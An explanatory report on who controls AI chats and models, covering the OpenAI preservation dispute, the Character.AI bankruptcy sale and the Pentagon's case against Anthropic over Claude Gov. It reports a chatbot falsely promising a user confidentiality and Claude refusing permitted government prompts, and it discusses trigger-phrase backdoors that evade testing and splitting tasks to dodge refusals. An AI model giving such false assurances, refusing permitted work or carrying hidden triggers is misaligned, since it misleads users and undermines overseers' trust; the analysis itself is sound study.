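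The parties later disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept enough. In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted logs and had hidden for two years that it had tools to search its data for their work (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August, OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order or misrepresented its search abilities (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). After more than a year, the two sides still could not agree on what OpenAI had deleted, even though the plaintiffs had lawyers, experts and a judge who could compel answers, and so had a much better chance of finding out than an ordinary user does.

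During the dispute, OpenAI announced that it was developing encryption on users' devices to make chats inaccessible to everyone else, including OpenAI. Under the plan, automated systems would look for misuse, and human reviewers would see only the most serious cases. If the model runs on OpenAI's servers, this would presumably require enclaves as well.

### Demands from a foreign government

Choosing a data center in its own country does not necessarily keep a customer's data away from foreign authorities if the operator is a foreign company. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American providers can be legally required to hand over data they control even when they store it abroad.

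In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never, without France's agreement, give US authorities data on French citizens that public bodies had entrusted to it. Carniaux said he could not guarantee this, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft contests unfounded demands.

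The testimony is evidence that the law limits what Microsoft can promise, not that any data leaked. Microsoft can honestly promise to store data in Europe and to resist legally weak demands for it, but it cannot promise to refuse a legally valid demand.

Encryption would help if the customer alone had the key, because Microsoft could then hand over only ciphertext. But to run a model on the data, the customer would have to release the key to an enclave. The main makers of enclave hardware, AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, are also American companies, so a French ministry would still depend on firms subject to US law. Still, to meet a demand for readable data, someone would have to defeat the enclave or change its software, which is much harder than copying a file.

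### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional or user-made characters, and many users confided in them as friends or therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The company's assets included users' chat histories.

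IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* quotes Character.AI's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the sale of at least some chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

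The chatbots gave much firmer assurances. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which one chatbot posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". The language model that generated this promise had no control over what the company did with the conversation.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They said it would include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The chats were linked to internet addresses and to risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to some users. The attorneys general argued that bankruptcy does not exempt a company from privacy law, and that the buyer would not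 have to honor users' deletion requests. They also complained that the agreement did not stop the buyer from reselling the data (Engadget, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*).

The first bidder for the app and its data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that its founders had created the day before Character.AI selected it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that the two companies signed on November 16. Character.AI made statements in it about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but those statements expired when the sale closed. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules for afterwards. The contract also required a court order that

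- let the chats move without anyone's further consent,
- protected the buyer from claims over users' earlier conversations, and
- placed no obligations on the buyer that it had not accepted.

The court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to assess the sale. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog objected to the choice of bidder but withdrew their objections after the bidder disclosed its financial backer, the investment firm Octave.

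Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. Character.AI adds that the buyer is committed to its high privacy standards, a promise that was not in the November contract. The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent license to some of Character.AI's technology.

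The exclusion of minors is better than the states had feared, but it may not remove everything the company learned from children. Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, and those models are part of the sale. Jones points out that deleting a chat does not delete its effect on a model, which may still reproduce personal details. The states' filing cites earlier cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required companies to destroy such models. In 2022, for example, the diet company WW International had to destroy models it had built with data from children under 13. Character.AI reportedly told the buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from, so a court could in principle determine which models are affected.

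Courts have allowed comparable sales. Serrano-Román's *23andMe's genetic data sale shifts privacy scrutiny to buyer* reports that in June 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved the sale of genetic data from the DNA testing company 23andMe, although several states objected that customers had not explicitly agreed to it. A user who distrusts a buyer is therefore safest deleting the account before the sale closes, as Character.AI reminded its users they could do.

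### Employees who misuse their access

An employee can break a company's promises even when its management wants to keep them. In 2010, Google dismissed an engineer for violating its privacy policies after reports that the engineer had looked at teenagers' chats and call records. The engineer's job was to keep Google's services running, which required broad access to its systems.

According to a 2023 FTC complaint against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, a Ring employee spent several months in 2017 watching thousands of videos from cameras in women's bedrooms and other private rooms. At the time, Ring let every employee view any customer's videos. The company learned of the misuse from another employee and could not determine how many others had done the same, because it had not monitored who watched what. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain videos, along with any models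 and algorithms derived from them.

The Google and Ring cases did not involve chatbots, but an AI company's staff can have the same kind of access to stored chats. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports that two ChatGPT users proposed a class action in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. If the allegation is true, the company itself arranged the access, unlike in the Google and Ring cases.

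### Why promises protect less than technical limits

An operator that makes a promise about stored data can still read it. Ring's employee did not have to get past any security measure, and OpenAI could comply with Wang's order by no longer deleting files. If a provider does not have the key, a judge who orders it to hand over the data will get only ciphertext.

Breaches of a promise are also hard to notice. Even Ring's managers could not reconstruct what their own staff had done.

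Compensation comes only after the harm, and it cannot make a chat about self-harm private again. Users may also never receive it, because a bankrupt company has to divide its assets among its creditors. The buyer in the Character.AI case also asked for protection against claims over earlier conversations. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters a healthy company much more than one that is about to close.

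Finally, a contract normally binds only those who agree to it. The publishers' lawyers, a foreign government and a new owner have made no promise to the user. This is the most serious weakness of contractual promises in the OpenAI and Character.AI cases, because neither depended on the provider setting out to deceive its users.

### Enclaves depend on promises too

A customer who uses an enclave still has to trust the chip maker and the data center owner. The chip maker promises that it has kept its signing keys secret and that its firmware works as documented. The data center owner promises not to tap the memory bus the way the TEE.fail researchers did.

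But promises backed by an enclave are harder to break unnoticed. An employee with database access can read a chat in seconds. To read the same chat in an enclave, someone must find an unpatched flaw, work on the server with special equipment, or get a harmful program approved. This requires skill and often several people, and it can leave evidence. The chip maker normally has no access to the customer's data, so it would need the operator's cooperation to misuse its own keys.

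Enclaves alone would not have changed the outcome of the OpenAI and Character.AI cases. Both disputes were about conversations the companies had stored to show users their history, train models or investigate misuse. Character.AI could have run every model in an enclave and still had chats from 21 million accounts to sell, if it had saved them in a database it could read. To prevent this, a service must either keep no history, as with Meta's Private Processing, or encrypt it with a key that only the user's device has.

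Even then, whoever buys the company also gets the right to release new software. The old chats would stay encrypted until the user next opened them, but a new version of the app could then send the buyer a readable copy.

### What only a contract can provide

Contracts remain necessary because hardware cannot oblige anyone to act. A service agreement can promise a certain uptime and compensation for failures, and it can require the provider to report a breach, give notice before changing its policy, or return the customer's data when the agreement ends. AWS's service terms for Nitro, for example, reinforce a technical design with a promise.

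| Customer's concern | What a contract can do | What an enclave can do |
|---|---|---|
| The service fails | Set an uptime target and compensation | Nothing |
| The provider changes its software | Require notice or consent | Show a new measurement, if the customer checks it |
| The provider uses answers it has lawfully received | Forbid certain uses | Nothing once the data has left the enclave |
| An employee is curious | Allow dismissal and a claim afterwards | Block access, unless the approved software permits it |
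| The provider is sold | Bind the buyer, if the buyer or a court accepts the terms | Leave the buyer with ciphertext, if the key is elsewhere |

Public law can also protect people who have no bargaining power. The attorneys general could object to the sale without having a contract with Character.AI, and the company excluded minors' accounts after they did. A regulator can investigate a company, penalize it and order it to destroy a model. An enclave might have prevented some of the harm, but it could not have done any of these things.

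### Orders to change the software

A court that cannot get readable data from a provider may order it to write software that collects the data. In 2016, a US judge ordered Apple to write a version of the iPhone's software that would let the FBI try to unlock an attacker's phone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the request after finding another way into the phone, so higher courts never decided whether the order was lawful.

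Suppose a court ordered a provider to save every chat from a service that runs in enclaves and publishes its software's measurements in a public log. The provider would have to write a new version of the software and log its measurement before users' apps would connect to it. The public could see the new entry even if the court forbade the provider to explain it.

If the provider had published its source code and a reproducible build, researchers could find the lines that save the chats. Otherwise, the new entry would look like any other update, especially in a service with weekly releases like Meta's. Apple has up to 90 days to publish a logged version, so the software could also collect chats before anyone examined it.

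A court might instead want one person's chats. If the provider made a separate version for that person, the log would reveal it. But the provider could give everyone a version that saves chats only from accounts on a list, and load the list as a setting that the measurement does not cover. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in Meta's service before launch. Anonymous credentials would make such a list less useful, because the server would process each chat without the user's identity.

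The log can only give users a chance to notice a harmful version and leave. But if the service had erased earlier chats, an order could cover only chats sent after the change. OpenAI's 30-day deletion period gave its users less protection, because chats they had deleted were still on its servers when Wang's order arrived.

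## The Pentagon dispute over who could change or stop Claude

In 2026, two US courts examined how much control Anthropic keeps over Claude when the model runs on someone else's machines. The customer was the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic said it had no means of doing so. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could do this, but it still won one of the two cases because the judges considered Anthropic's influence through training and possible updates sufficient.

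### Claude on government systems

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon gets access to Claude. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. Anthropic supplies the models to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the models run on the platforms of partner companies, including cloud providers. The cloud company is therefore the operator, Anthropic is the model owner, and the Pentagon is the data owner.

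Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

The contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems.

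### What the Pentagon feared

The designation was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation if it believed someone had crossed its "redlines". He also warned of hidden backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a court declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation.

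Michael pointed to two incidents. In the first, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The second was a meeting in December 2025 at which, Michael said, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

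Neither incident is evidence of technical control. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so even a rule requiring the Pentagon to call first would have worked only if the Pentagon chose to call.

### Anthropic's account and the government's retreat

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector submitted declarations saying that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The model is static, so it cannot degrade or change on its own. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace it.

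Before each replacement, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model's security and behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic doesn't carry out or supervise these tests, and the new model goes into use only after the Pentagon approves it. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company told the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no "kill switch" and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models.

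In a second declaration on March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and discussed only the risk of updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin treated this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded.

Anthropic had an interest in saying that it lacked control. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers were in the best position to find a remote connection, and the government offered no evidence of one. The government also did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's technology had found wrongdoing. Anthropic's account is therefore fairly strong evidence about Claude Gov. That account does not apply to customers who use Claude through Anthropic's own API, where Anthropic runs the inference service and can change the model or cut off a customer at any time.

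### Who held which power

A model owner can influence a model without having any access to the machines it runs on.

| Power | Over a running copy of Claude Gov | Through training and later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The operator can read prompts and weights unless an enclave prevents it. Anthropic cannot see the prompts. | Anthropic has its own copy of the weights, but they do not show how the Pentagon uses the model. |
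| Change | The operator can alter the model or its software. Anthropic cannot. | Anthropic decides how to train each version. The Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. |
| Pause | The operator can stop the machine, and the Pentagon can stop using the model. Anthropic can do neither. | Anthropic can train the model to refuse certain tasks or decline to supply another version. |
| Copy | The operator can copy the weights, although without the key it gets only ciphertext if they are encrypted. | Anthropic can give the same or a similar model to other customers. |

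The cloud company therefore had more of the power the Pentagon feared than Anthropic did. But the government itself stopped Claude. Within days of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove the tools.

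Anthropic could have had an off switch if the enclave had needed regular permission from Anthropic to keep the key to the weights. For a military customer, that requirement would create the danger Michael described.

### The California ruling

The government had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one law allowed an ordinary lawsuit in California, while challenges under the other go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

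Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms, even if the customer finds those terms unreasonable.

By then, the government's case rested on the possibility that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and controls when to deploy it, so there was no emergency. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Many other software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and the government set Anthropic apart only because it no longer trusted the company.

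Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Those findings did not depend only on who controlled the model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." For Claude Gov, however, Anthropic had that control only through the contract and whatever it had trained the model to refuse.

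### The appeals court ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. In their view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty", although one with "noble intentions".

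The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, so it did not need to find that Anthropic could reach a running copy. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had abandoned that claim in this case too. The point about updates is weaker than it sounds, because the California record shows that an update is a whole new model that the Pentagon would first test and approve.

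The judges also worried about refusals. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Lin's ruling describes one such case from 2025, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem.

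An unexpected refusal can be as disruptive to the user as a remote shutdown, but nobody at Anthropic decides to refuse at that moment, and the company cannot choose which operation to interrupt. Testers can also look for refusals before deployment, whereas a remote off switch would not affect the model's answers until someone used it.

At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority instead accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

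Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows words about sabotage and malice. Under a broader reading, she argued, the government could label any contractor a risk for openly enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. It could presumably also cover every AI developer, since all of them shape their models' behavior through training.

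On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic wrote in its petition that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

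### What attestation could have shown

Attestation could have settled part of the argument. After testing a version of Claude Gov, the Pentagon could have recorded the hashes of its weights and inference software and accepted only enclaves whose attestation matched them. If the hardware was sound, the Pentagon would then have known that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company had substituted another version. This would also have addressed the memo's claim about drift, because further training would have changed the hash of the weights.

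The evidence would be most useful against the cloud company, which has the machines, and would add less against Anthropic, which had no access to them.

A matching hash would not rule out hidden behavior, such as giving bad advice whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Only testing or close study of the model might reveal such behavior.

Testing has limits too. Suppose an unwanted refusal occurs in 1 out of 100,000 prompts of the kind the Pentagon uses. If testers try 10,000 such prompts at random, the chance that they never see it is

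(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

They would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes the test prompts resemble real ones, which is doubtful for a military crisis that nobody has foreseen. Random testing would be even less likely to find a deliberate backdoor, since whoever built it could choose a trigger phrase that testers would never try.

A model whose weights stay the same can still surprise its users, because its answers depend on prompts that may be unlike anything in the tests. The majority's worry about unexpected refusals was reasonable in this respect, although it applies to any supplier's model.

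### Enforcing limits on a host the owner cannot see

Anthropic had the opposite problem. It wanted to prevent two uses of Claude, but Lin found that its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. If the Pentagon broke the agreement, Anthropic might learn of it only from a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon itself.

The supplier can train the model to refuse the prohibited tasks without having access to the host. But the model receives only what its users give it, which might not show whether the people in a database are Americans, or whether a program will send the model's answer to a weapon. Users could also divide a prohibited task into harmless-looking parts, and an operator who can read the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, training a model to refuse can also count as a reason to exclude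 its supplier.

Another option is to put a filter in the enclave and release the key to the weights only to software that includes the filter. Anthropic would not have to see any prompts, and the Pentagon could inspect the filter before accepting it. But the filter would have the same difficulty recognizing context, and it would amount to an automatic veto. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. A government that controls the building could also try the physical attacks that enclaves do not withstand.

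The two sides could instead appoint an independent inspector with a security clearance to read the logs and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had kept to the limits. This would not block a prohibited use, and Anthropic would have to trust the inspector and trust that the logs were complete.

Without any of these, Anthropic's main leverage is over future versions. It can end the contract or decline to supply the next model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic cannot withdraw a copy the Pentagon already has. That copy could keep doing prohibited work for as long as the Pentagon finds it useful and the cloud company is willing to run it.
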